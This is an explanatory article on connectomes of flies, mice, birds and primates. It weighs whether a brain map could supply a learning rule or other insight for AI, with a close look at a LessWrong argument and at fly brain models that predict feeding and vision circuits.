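# Which animal brain AI would have to learn from: fly, mouse, bird or primate connectomes

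## Brain maps and the animals compared

A connectome is a map of every neuron in all or part of a brain, and of the synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another. Neurons are cells that receive signals through a tree of fine branches, called dendrites, and send their own signals along a branching fibre called the axon. Many neurons have thousands of partners, some of them far away in the brain. The neuroscientist Olaf Sporns and his colleagues coined the word "connectome" in 2005, according to the Science News article *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain*.

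Synapses differ in strength. Changes in their strength or number, called plasticity, are the physical basis of most learning. A learning rule describes how each synapse changes, given the activity and signals that reach it. Any good rule has to deal with credit assignment, the problem of working out which of the many synapses involved should change after a good or bad outcome. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI, do this efficiently by calculating how much each connection contributed to the error. Nobody yet fully knows how brains do it.

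Some people expect a wiring map to supply an idea that AI still lacks. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence helped pay for the largest map of mouse brain tissue because it wanted "to reverse engineer the algorithms of the brain" for use in machine learning, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025). Mammals are of interest because they can make complex decisions from small amounts of data. Others see promise in much smaller animals. Carlos Ribeiro, whose group in Lisbon helped map the male fruit fly, said that the fly's nervous system could suggest principles for more efficient artificial systems, as reported in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (2026). Biologists now have complete maps of the adult fly, but these have changed AI little. Some conclude that the missing idea is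 in a bigger brain, such as a mouse's. AI may also reach its goals without learning from brain maps.

The goal is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people can, and more cheaply. Its effects would be on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### How a map is made

Making a connectome destroys the brain. Researchers fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, take it out, and image it finely enough to follow wires far thinner than an ordinary light microscope can resolve. Most teams use electron microscopes. They image the tissue in extremely thin layers, because a wire is hard to follow when others just above or below it blur the picture. A team can cut the brain into slices and then photograph them, which Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, compare to the frames of a film. Or it can photograph the face of a solid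 block, remove the top layer, photograph the new face, and repeat.

Fly researchers have imaged both thin sections and blocks of tissue. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 *Nature* paper on a female fly, describes cutting 7,010 sections, each 45 nanometres thick, and collecting them on tape. For the male fly, researchers kept seven microscopes running on blocks of tissue for 13 months and produced 160 trillion image points, each 8 nanometres on a side.

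Expansion microscopy, a newer method, enlarges brain tissue instead of cutting it finely. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells to four to eight times its original size, which makes the synapses visible under a light microscope. Light microscopy also lets them tag particular molecules, and so tell cell types apart. They can give each neuron its own molecular barcode, so that software can match up the broken pieces of one cell. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, think this method may scale to mammals more cheaply than electron microscopy.

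Whichever microscope is used, software then stacks the images and traces the cells. One widely used type of program, the flood-filling network, starts from a single pixel and finds all the other pixels that belong to the same cell. Another program marks the synapses. Both make mistakes. Tracing errors either fuse two neurons into one or break one neuron into fragments. People then correct the mistakes, a step called proofreading, which takes most of the human time and accounts for much of the cost. Proofreading the male fly took 29 people three years, or about 44 person-years of work. The female brain and nerve cord took 155 people about 38.6 person-years.

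### The animals and their brains

The table lists ten animals that come up in arguments about which brain to map. The figures for the roundworm, adult fly, zebrafish, mouse and human mostly follow the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. The bird and primate figures are rougher. Anatomists get such counts by dissolving brain tissue and counting cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. The chimpanzee figure is extrapolated from the size of its brain.

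| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | State of mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 | Complete, in about ten datasets |
| Fruit fly, larva | about 3,000 | well below the adult's | Complete brain, 2023 |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 (166,000 with nerve cord) | 0.04 (0.08 with nerve cord) | Complete, female and male |
| Zebrafish, larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 | Whole brain imaged and traced by software; proofreading under way |
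| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 | 1 mm³ of visual cortex |
| Zebra finch (a songbird) | about 130 million | about 350 | Small pieces |
| Raven (crow family) | about 2 billion | about 14,000 | No whole-brain map |
| Macaque | about 6 billion | about 85,000 | No whole-brain map; early work under way |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion (estimate) | about 400,000 | No whole-brain map |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex |

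Biologists drew the first map, of the roundworm, by hand over about a decade. The adult fly's brain is the largest anyone has finished mapping. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2024) maps the female brain, with 139,255 neurons. The male map, published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, has about 166,000 neurons and covers the whole central nervous system: the brain, the nerve cord that does the job of a spinal cord, and the neck that joins them. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) calls it the largest whole-brain connectome to date.

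Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, give 125 million connections for the male fly map, while press reports, such as The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, give more than 300 million. The two figures count different things and can be reconciled using the preprint by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Their software found 46 million sending sites and linked them to 312 million receiving sites, since one sending site in a fly usually faces several receivers. The larger figure counts all of these contacts. The smaller counts only the 40.1%, or about 125 million, in which both ends belong to neurons the team had proofread. In the rest, at least one end sits on a loose fragment that nobody has attached to its cell. The dataset still holds 84.6 million such fragments, most of them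 tiny.

The smaller number is the useful one for following a signal from cell to cell. A third figure, 25.6 million, is the number of pairs of connected neurons, regardless of how many contacts each pair shares.

The map is "complete" in the sense that the team traced essentially every neuron it could, but well under half of the contacts have a known cell on both sides. In the 2026 map of the female brain and cord, the share is 18%. Most of the gaps are on the receiving side, where the twigs are thinnest and hardest to trace. In the male fly, about 18% of the contacts the synapse detector marked were false, and it missed about 19% of the real ones.

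Errors in the maps probably matter less than they might seem to. Berg and colleagues could match 97.5% of the male's neurons to a cell type in an earlier fly map, and the relative strengths of connections between cell types in the 2026 female map agree well with those in other maps. Errors concentrated in particular pathways would have made that agreement hard to get. Total connection counts are harder to compare. The male count is about twice the 54.5 million connections that Science News gives for the 2024 female brain, but it includes a nerve cord and comes from different images and software, so it doesn't show that males have twice as many connections.

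The largest finished piece of a mouse connectome is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses. It makes up between 0.22% and 0.24% of the brain by volume and about 0.17% by neurons, though Princeton's account puts it at about one-thousandth of a mouse connectome. The cube is about 25 times the volume of a fly's brain but holds fewer neurons, because mammalian neurons are much larger. Software did the tracing, and people had proofread a major part of it but not all when the results came out in April 2025. The map ends at the edges of the cube, so it often cannot show where a signal from elsewhere in the brain began.

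The human piece is about the same size but a much smaller share of the whole brain, about 0.00007%.

### What a map leaves out

Before the adult fly maps were finished, Scheffer and Meinertzhagen asked in *A connectome is not enough* (2021) what else biologists would need to understand the fly's brain. By their test, which comes from engineering, you understand a system when you can predict, without running the experiment, what will happen if you switch a part of it on or off. They found at least 15 areas where a connectome alone would fall short of that.

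The most obvious thing missing from a connectome is the strength of each synapse. An electron microscope shows that a contact exists, but it does not measure how strongly one cell drives the other. It also does not directly show whether the contact excites or inhibits the receiving cell, which depends on the chemical messenger (the neurotransmitter) and the receptors that pick it up.

Part of this has become easier to infer since 2021. Image-recognition networks can now predict a neuron's transmitter from the look of its synapses, and the recent fly maps include such predictions. Berg and colleagues label a cell type "unclear" when the prediction is weak. They also hold back every prediction of serotonin and octopamine unless an experiment supports it, because there is little data to check those two against. Researchers estimate the strength of a connection from the number of synapses between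 the two cells. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, the weight of a connection is its synapse count as a share of all the synapses the receiving cell gets. The paper warns that scores built this way are no substitute for experiments. Synapse counts are still useful, since computer models that start from the fly's wiring already predict some of its feeding and grooming circuits.

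Receptors are harder to identify from a brain map. T5, a cell type in the fly's visual system, responds to movement in a particular direction, which requires it to respond differently at the base and the tip of its dendrite. But its main inputs all seem to use the same transmitter, acetylcholine. The most likely explanation is that T5 has different receptors at different points along the dendrite, and an ordinary electron-microscope map does not show them.

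Gap junctions, also called electrical synapses, join two cells directly, so current passes between them without a transmitter. They show up poorly in the tissue preparations that connectome teams normally use. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen suggest inferring them by combining gene-expression data with a connectome. The gene-expression data can show which cell types make the proteins that form these junctions, and the connectome lists which cells touch. Cells that touch and make the right proteins may well be joined. The two researchers call the method possible but unproven, and it is better at ruling junctions out than at confirming them.

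Chemical signals that diffuse through tissue are probably the worst case for a wiring diagram. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and many small proteins called neuropeptides, can act well beyond the nearest synapse. In the mushroom body, the insect brain structure that stores learned associations (mainly of smells with reward or punishment), dopamine seems to act over a radius of about two micrometres, roughly ten times the width of the fine neural branches there. Only four neurons in the fly are thought to release SIFamide, a peptide with a role in sleep and sexual behaviour, but its receptors are found all over the brain. A wiring diagram would make those four cells look far less influential than they are. There are hundreds of known and suspected modulators, and their effects may not simply add up when they act together. Gene-expression data can help show which cells release a modulator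 and which can sense it, but working out what the signal does takes experiments.

The map also doesn't show how easily each cell fires or in what pattern, which depends on its ion channels, the pores that let charge through its membrane. Jain and Lichtman propose that machine-learning models could fill in values for these properties if researchers recorded activity in a piece of brain and then mapped the same piece. The mouse project did both, recording activity by imaging the animal's neurons while it ran on a treadmill and watched film clips. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings made without intervening in the activity often fit more than one set of values. To find the right set, researchers may have to switch particular neurons on or off and record the effects.

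These gaps matter a great deal for emulation, which means building a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's causal dynamics as well as its outward behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues explain the difference between reproducing dynamics and reproducing behaviour with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. The gaps matter less to AI researchers looking for a design idea, who could take a useful pattern from the wiring without knowing the firing properties of every cell.

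For anyone looking for a learning rule, the last gap is time, because a connectome records one moment in the life of one animal. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen cite evidence suggesting that learning in the fly's mushroom body changes the strength of existing synapses without adding or removing any. If so, a fly that had learned to avoid a smell could have the same synapse counts where the memory is stored as a fly that had not. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen's table of open problems rates the understanding of plasticity, including its timing and rules, as low, and lists it among the problems for which methods are missing or the best approach is unclear.

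A map can still help if other evidence shows how a circuit changes. In September 2026 a team led from Columbia University published a connectome of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain, a circuit that learns to predict sensory signals, and combined it with other information about how the circuit learns. Januszewski and Jain, whose group at Google helped with the mapping, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

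## The claim that the missing insight lies between fly and chimpanzee

Anyone who hopes that a connectome will help AI has to decide which brain to map. RussellThor, a user of the online forum LessWrong, gave an answer around the end of 2024, in a short post and the discussion beneath it. He scattered the steps over several comments. Put in order, they are:

1. Present AI, meaning large language models and the transformer, the network design they use, will stall before it becomes transformative.
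2. Brains have something that it lacks, probably a better learning rule.
3. Someone who had a chimpanzee's connectome and knew everything about how its brain worked could easily scale it up to human intelligence or beyond, because the two species' brains have no major differences.
4. The fly connectome exists and has led to no major advance in AI.
5. Mammals and birds seem to learn better than, say, lizards.

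RussellThor concludes that the missing insight lies between the fly and the chimpanzee, and his best guess is the mouse. He also thinks it is important to understand the cortical column, a small vertical patch of mammalian cortex that some neuroscientists regard as a repeated unit of computation. If they are right, stacking many copies of one well-understood column might scale at least fairly well.

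### How well the premises hold up

Fast progress since 2024 has counted against the prediction of a stall, but RussellThor is not alone in making it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, expects superintelligence to come from a brain-like kind of AI that is very different from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

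RussellThor's main evidence that something is missing is the amount of data machines need. He says that Tesla's driving software needs more than 10,000 times as much data as a human to learn. He gives no source for the number, and the ratio depends on which data one counts. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a commenter who thinks brains learn from far less data still calls the comparison "a bit subtle", and estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. If that data counts, a learner driver has had perhaps 17 years of it before the first lesson.

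RussellThor calls the missing insight "the neural code", by which he seems to mean the learning rule. Neurons don't learn by backpropagation, the error-tracing method used to train artificial networks, and he is fairly sure that nobody has published what they do instead. Byrnes described a similar view in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, where he assumed for the sake of argument that human intelligence has a "secret sauce" that looks like a learning algorithm and differs fundamentally from the one in deep learning. He added that he didn't exactly believe these assumptions.

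Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, rejects this premise. In his lecture slides, *Critique of Pure Learning*, he argues that animals learn no better than machines do, and that they look like fast learners because they are born with most of what they need. Laboratory trainers have to adapt each task to what the animal already does by instinct. If Zador is right, a mouse brain could still be useful to AI, but researchers would not find a better learning rule in it.

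The two ends of RussellThor's range also rest on different assumptions. For the chimpanzee, he supposes a connectome and complete knowledge of how the brain works. For the fly, he supposes only a connectome, and nobody fully understands the fly. Its wiring may contain the insight without anyone having recognised it, in which case a mouse connectome could change AI just as little. His comparison with lizards favours birds as much as mice, and he cites no evidence for it. He also allows that neurons grown in a dish, which one company has taught to play the video game Pong, might reveal enough, though he doubts it.

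### The forecasts and the reply

RussellThor expects artificial general intelligence, which he equates with transformative AI, within two years of the first complete map of a mammal's brain. If the mapping takes five years, that would be about 2032. He considers such a project far better value for reaching that goal than large training runs or a one-gigawatt data centre. He also expects a few years beforehand in which companies stop building larger data centres and nobody knows where progress will come from.

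His post links to *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024), the mapping plan of the non-profit E11 Bio. Payne predicted that a whole mouse connectome could be ready within five years if the group could image about ten times as much tissue per year. Five years from that announcement is December 2029, and two more years bring it to the end of 2031, so the forecast of 2032 leaves almost no room for delay in the mapping.

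Two years is also a short time to find a principle in a map, turn it into an algorithm and scale it up. In the best-known precedent, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats inspired convolutional networks, the image-recognition systems that helped to start the present boom in AI. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, note that decades passed between the discovery and its use. They think a shortage of people trained in both neuroscience and AI may explain the delay. AI systems that can do research may shorten it next time.

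The main reply in the thread came from a user who agreed that AI will gain a lot from a better understanding of mammal and bird brains, but didn't think a lack of scans was what was holding researchers back. The user argued that neuroscientists already know enough about the features that all members of a species share, but that the findings are scattered over tens of thousands of papers. Someone has to make sense of them, and then build models that keep the details that matter and leave out the rest, so that they need little compute. Nobody can yet say for certain which details matter, so this would take a lot of trial and error, much of which could go on in parallel. The user expected language models to become good enough to help with both jobs, and so expected general AI by 2026 to 2028 even if language models stopped improving with scale.

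RussellThor answered that Google DeepMind already works heavily on biology and would probably have found the idea if it were in the literature. The other user replied that DeepMind employs a tiny fraction of the scientists who study the brain, and has explored biology only as much as one rover has explored Mars. RussellThor accepted this but still thought one specific thing was missing. He compared AI researchers to people who have detailed plans for a passenger jet but whose metal is too weak to make a wing, so they need better metal rather than more plans. If progress depends on a single large idea, language models would have to be nearly as inventive as the people who propose new learning algorithms before they could help much. AI has come a good deal closer to that since he wrote.

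He then weakened the case for his own choice of animal. He wrote that a project aimed specifically at the neural code would try to watch connections form during learning. Fixed scans of a mouse could help somewhat, but so could watching a zebrafish's brain or working with neurons in a dish, and researchers could ignore the details peculiar to higher mammals. If the missing insight is a learning rule, a fixed scan of a mouse brain is probably not the best way to look for it.

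### Five things a brain could teach

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "insight", which can mean at least five things: an architecture, a learning rule, a set of reward functions, innate structure, or a copy of a brain that runs on a computer. The smallest animal worth mapping depends on which one researchers want.

An architecture is an arrangement of parts and the connections among them. The architecture of convolutional networks is loosely based on the cat's brain. AI could borrow the cortical column in the same way, and to study it researchers need an animal with a mammalian cortex, for which the mouse is the obvious choice. Other designs, such as circuits that steer an animal towards food, exist in much smaller brains.

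Learning rules are probably widespread, since even the fly's mushroom body and the elephantnose fish's hindbrain learn, but it is unclear whether such rules are powerful enough to interest AI researchers. Zador and colleagues wrote that brains are full of loops, in which signals return to where they started, and that brains solve the credit assignment problem in these networks very efficiently. AI developers had no efficient method for this at the time, so they relied on networks that mostly run in one direction. Researchers could study a fish if fish brains have such a method, but they would need a mammal if only the cortex has it.

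A reward function determines which outcomes count as good or bad, and therefore what a learner pursues. Flies get hungry, but studying how a brain produces parental care requires a species that looks after its young. According to the introduction to a 2024 podcast interview from The Transmitter, Zador is interested in how animals balance many objectives at once, which he calls alignment. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, proposes a mouse connectome to help make AI safer, whereas RussellThor wants one to help make AI more capable. The circuits for drives such as hunger and parental care lie largely outside the cortex. In a comment on Byrnes's post *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, a software engineer at the Princeton lab that led the first adult fly map agreed that connectomes might be more interesting for these other regions than for the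 cortex.

Innate structure is the wiring that an animal's genes lay down before it has learned anything. Zador's examples include two related species of mice that build different burrows. Pups of one species raised by mothers of the other still grew up to dig like their own kind. Zador argues that the genome can't list every connection in a human brain, because the list would take about 10¹⁵ bits and the genome has only about 10⁹. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and it means the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain.

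Zador and his colleague Alexei Koulakov turned this idea into an algorithm. A small network, standing in for the genome, receives the labels of two neurons in a larger network and calculates how strongly to connect them. The researchers train the large network, fit the small one to the result, use the small one to generate a new large network, and repeat. In one test, a large network with about 3.3 million connection strengths learned to play the video game *Beam Rider*. The small network that generated those strengths had 9,994 parameters. Performance stayed good at up to 3,600-fold compression. The researchers got the idea from counting bits and didn't need a connectome.

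Emulation, which means making a running copy of a brain, is the most demanding use of a brain map. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes separates the copy from the learning rule by imagining the software in two parts. One would be readable code for the brain's learning algorithms, and the other would be enormous, unreadable tables of numbers, taken from a scan, that hold one person's experiences and beliefs. AI developers could use the code without the tables. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses the same separation to warn that work towards a full human copy would first yield partial ones, which AI companies could use long before the full copy existed.

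A large simulation can look like a working copy of a brain without being one. In 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections rather than from a connectome. Even a true emulation of a mouse would have only a mouse's abilities. Doing human work would require emulating a human brain, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts that in the mid-2040s at the earliest unless general AI comes first. Even those forecasts are mostly for simulating a few seconds of brain activity. Each human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

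| What researchers want | Smallest animal likely to serve | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Mouse, for the cortical column; a fly for simpler circuits | Which animals have the structure |
| Learning rule | Perhaps a fly or a fish; a mouse if the rule belongs to the cortex | Whether simpler brains use a rule strong enough for AI |
| Reward functions | Fly, for hunger; mouse, for care of young | Which animals have the drive |
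| Innate structure | Probably a fly | Whether the wiring is too big for the genome to list |
| Running copy | Human, for human-level work | A copy has only the abilities of its original |

The entries are judgements. The one for learning rules is the least certain, and RussellThor's argument mostly depends on it.

### The test for a minimal model

The brain to look for is a minimal model, the smallest brain that meets three conditions: it contains the insight, researchers can measure it well enough to show the insight, and it works in a way that carries over to larger systems. RussellThor's argument is mainly about the first condition, but failing any of the three could explain why the fly hasn't changed AI. The fly's failure is a reason to study a bigger brain only if the fly lacks the insight. If the problem is measurement, a mouse brain will be even harder to measure.

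The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how a brain can meet two conditions and fail the third. If researchers want to know how a genome specifies a working nervous system, the worm contains an example, and biologists have measured it better than any other animal. But it has only 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses. Naming the two neurons that a synapse joins takes about 18 bits, so a list of every synapse would need around 126,000 bits. Zador puts the worm's genome at about 100 million bits. Its genes could in principle specify each connection individually, which human genes could not do. A method that works for the worm may therefore be useless for a large brain or a large artificial network.

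The fly is a better candidate by this measure. The same calculation for the male fly's 25.6 million connected pairs of neurons gives about 900 million bits, roughly three times what a fly's genome can hold. Flies must already use some kind of compression, which is why the table lists the fly for innate structure.

A human brain contains whatever makes people intelligent, so nothing has to carry over to a larger animal, but it is hard to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues, in a passage quoted in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, expect recordings of its activity at the level of single cells to stay out of reach, probably permanently, for physical and ethical reasons. The mouse may be a tolerable compromise, because it has a cortex and researchers can record from it and alter its genes. But whether the way its brain works carries over to human scale depends on the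 same assumption about scaling that RussellThor makes for the chimpanzee.

### Mouse-level AI as a milestone

Zador also puts the mouse at the centre of his plans for AI, but for a different reason. In his slides, he gives the goal as "Achieve mouse-level AI", meaning a machine that can do what a mouse does. He thinks this would be a solid foundation for everything else. He draws on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that abstract reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top of a billion years of evolved skill at perceiving and moving. On this view, giving a machine a mouse's abilities is harder than adding abstract reasoning to it.

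Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" for this goal. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulated body, passes the embodied version if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living species. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. The researchers suggest a series of increasingly difficult tests on worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates, and they expect the step from animal to human level to be "considerably smaller" than the work before it. They favour rats, mice and monkeys partly because neuroscientists already have so much data on them.

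Someone could reach this milestone without a connectome by training a controller in a simulated body until it behaved like a mouse, and finishing the connectome might not bring anyone closer to building such a machine. The two goals overlap if the map makes the machine possible, and Zador and colleagues do list connectomes among the data that could guide its design. On the podcast Brain Inspired, Aran Nayebi suggested a stricter test that would bring the goals closer together, in which a model must also match the animal's internal representations, meaning the patterns of activity across its neurons. Checking that would require recordings from live animals more than a wiring map.

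AI's progress has not fit well with the order Zador and colleagues expected. Since 2022, AI has advanced a long way in mathematics and programming without first matching a mouse at moving through the world. Mouse-level behaviour may still be what robots lack, but AI evidently didn't need it to make progress in abstract reasoning.

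## What a fly's wiring predicts about the fly

With a finished map of the adult fly's brain, researchers can predict what the living animal's neurons will do and test those predictions. The two most thorough attempts are models published in *Nature* in the autumn of 2024. One covers the whole brain, using very simple neurons and almost no adjustable parameters. The other covers only the circuits that detect visual motion, and uses machine learning to estimate values the map doesn't supply. Neither model can learn from experience. The fly does much of its learning in the mushroom body, and biologists worked out the learning rule used there mostly without a map.

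### A whole brain of identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map of the female brain into a simulation of about 127,400 neurons. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its input, steadily loses charge, and fires a spike when its voltage reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same properties. The map supplies the number of synapses between each pair, and each neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether its synapses excite or inhibit.

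Two quantities describe the state of a neuron: *v*, its voltage above the resting level, and *g*, the input currently acting on it. They change like this:

dv/dt = (g − v) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When a partner fires, *g* jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse the two cells share, upwards if the partner excites and downwards if it inhibits. The neuron fires when *v* reaches 7 millivolts, then goes back to rest. The equations imply that a single spike from a partner raises *v* by at most about 16% of the jump in *g*, so a resting neuron needs excitation through roughly 160 synapses at almost the same moment to fire. The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. The researchers took the other constants from earlier recordings and models of flies.

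They tested the model first on feeding. A fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Biologists already knew which taste neurons detect sugar and that a motor neuron, MN9, lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. The model had to predict the activity linking them. When the researchers made the sugar neurons fire in the simulation, activity spread to 45 neurons at the weakest stimulation and 455 at the strongest, and MN9 fired. When they stimulated the sugar neurons on only one side of the head, the MN9 on the opposite side fired more strongly, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

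To check that the result depended on the wiring, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights at random. MN9 fired in every simulation with the true weights and in only 1 of 100 with shuffled ones, so having the same mix of strong and weak connections is not enough. The test is easy to pass, though, because a randomly wired brain ought to fail, and it doesn't show how accurate a map has to be.

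The largest test involved 106 types of cell in the feeding region. The researchers bred flies in which light would switch on one chosen type, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 of them did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but four of those also moved it. The model was therefore right about 101 types, or 95%. But most of the types have no effect on the proboscis, so always guessing "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time. The more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do move it.

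Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% if the 106-type screen is excluded. Some of the checks compared the model with existing results, but others were new, and a few of the new ones went against what a person would have guessed from the literature or the map.

One of these concerned taste neurons called Ir94e cells, which earlier work had linked to an attraction to low salt. In the model they inhibited MN9. When the researchers switched them on in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar. The model also correctly predicted that Ir94e cells, unlike the cells that detect bitter tastes, would not block the response to strong sugar.

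Shiu and colleagues also used their model to study the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would excite the cell, although the direct connections suggest that both would, and recordings from flies matched the prediction. The second group probably fails because it also excites three inhibitory neurons that connect to the same cell. When the researchers silenced those three in the model, the second group did excite the cell, but they had not tried this in a fly.

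Two of the model's mistakes probably come from biology it leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect unless other input is already keeping its targets active. In a real fly, many neurons are active all the time, and Phantom, one of the cells the model got wrong, probably works by quieting another inhibitory cell. Another cell, Usnea, matters a lot for feeding in real flies but not at all in the model. When researchers disabled, only in Usnea, a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. Usnea therefore probably releases a neuropeptide, and the model doesn't include neuropeptides.

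Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The simulated fly has no hunger or thirst, so it responds to sugar the same way every time. The model does correctly predict which cells take part in a short path from a sense organ to a muscle, and whether they increase or decrease the response.

### Training the numbers that the map leaves out

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, dropped the assumption that all neurons are alike. They repeated the wiring of 64 cell types in the optic lobe, the brain's visual processing area, across 721 columns, which correspond to the facets of the eye. The resulting network had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

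The wiring stayed fixed, and training could change only how quickly each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, and how strongly a single synapse acts in each kind of connection. These came to 734 numbers, whereas a network of the same size without a wiring map would have had well over a million. The team trained the network to judge how things move in video clips, using backpropagation only as a tool to find the 734 numbers. The training used no recordings from a fly.

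The researchers trained 50 copies of the model, which ended up with different values, and compared the ten best with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Some cells in the optic lobe respond when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Biologists had already established which change 32 of the cell types respond to, and the median prediction across the models was correct for all 32. The best model was correct for 30. The models also identified T4 and T5, the cells in which the fly's brain first distinguishes directions of movement.

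Lappalainen and colleagues then took away parts of the information to see which ones mattered.

| What the model had | Brighter or darker? | Direction of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Right | Right |
| Full wiring, random values for the other numbers | Right | Poor |
| Training, but only the wiring between cell types | Poor | Poor |
| Training, cell-to-cell wiring and signs, but no synapse counts | Right | Found the cells that respond to direction, but not which direction each prefers |

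So neither the wiring nor the task was enough alone. The signs of the connections mattered a great deal, and the team took them from gene expression data.

There are reasons not to read too much into this success. The researchers chose motion detection because people had studied it for decades, and they gave the network the circuit's task. For most of the brain, nobody could specify the task. John Tuthill, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington quoted in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, points out that most published models have made predictions about simple functions already understood from recordings. The model also got at least one cell type, Tm4, wrong, and it predicts motion sensitivity in several others where nobody had looked for it.

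### When one map fits several mechanisms

A model with the right wiring and the right task can still get a neuron wrong. In a made-up example, cell A excites cell B through ten synapses, and B excites cell C through ten more. Each synapse has strength *a* in the first connection and *b* in the second, and neither is known. If A's activity is 1, B's is 10*a* and C's is 100*ab*. A task that depends only on C can determine the product *ab* but not *a* or *b* separately. The circuit performs exactly as well with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 as with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, although B is twice as active in the second case. Combined with the task, a single recording from B would determine both numbers.

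In the fly, the T4c cell responds to upward movement. The 50 models built by Lappalainen and colleagues fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward movement, preferred downward movement, or had no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The correct group did best, but its error was less than half a percent lower than that of the group with the direction backwards. That margin is too small to justify choosing a mechanism, because a slightly different set of video clips might reverse it.

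Recording from one type of cell settles the question much more firmly. If researchers keep only the models in which T4c prefers upward movement, as it does in real flies, those models are also right about Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cells that send it signals. The models that get T4c's direction backwards also swap Mi4's and Mi9's preferences for brighter and darker.

Theoretical work suggests this holds more widely. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, a fixed wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, and recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which one is right. If so, a map greatly reduces the recording needed but doesn't eliminate it.

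How well a wiring map predicts neural activity also depends on how densely the neurons connect. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The typical correlation was 0.85 when networks had 10% of their possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80%. If the copy also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. Brains are sparsely connected, which should make prediction easier, but these networks were small and their signals ran one way, whereas brains are full of loops.

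Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University have since measured the responses of many cell types in the fly's visual system. They reported, in a 2025 preprint that The Transmitter describes, that wiring-based models didn't always predict these responses correctly. Cell types that shared some of their wiring did not necessarily respond to the same things. Many models also assume that a neuron with wide branches responds to a correspondingly wide part of the scene, which wasn't true in the flies. Clandinin thinks such models give a "sketch" of what a region does, and that people go wrong when they use them to infer an individual cell's job. This is compatible with the score of 32 out of 32, since whether a cell prefers brighter or darker spots is a coarse property.

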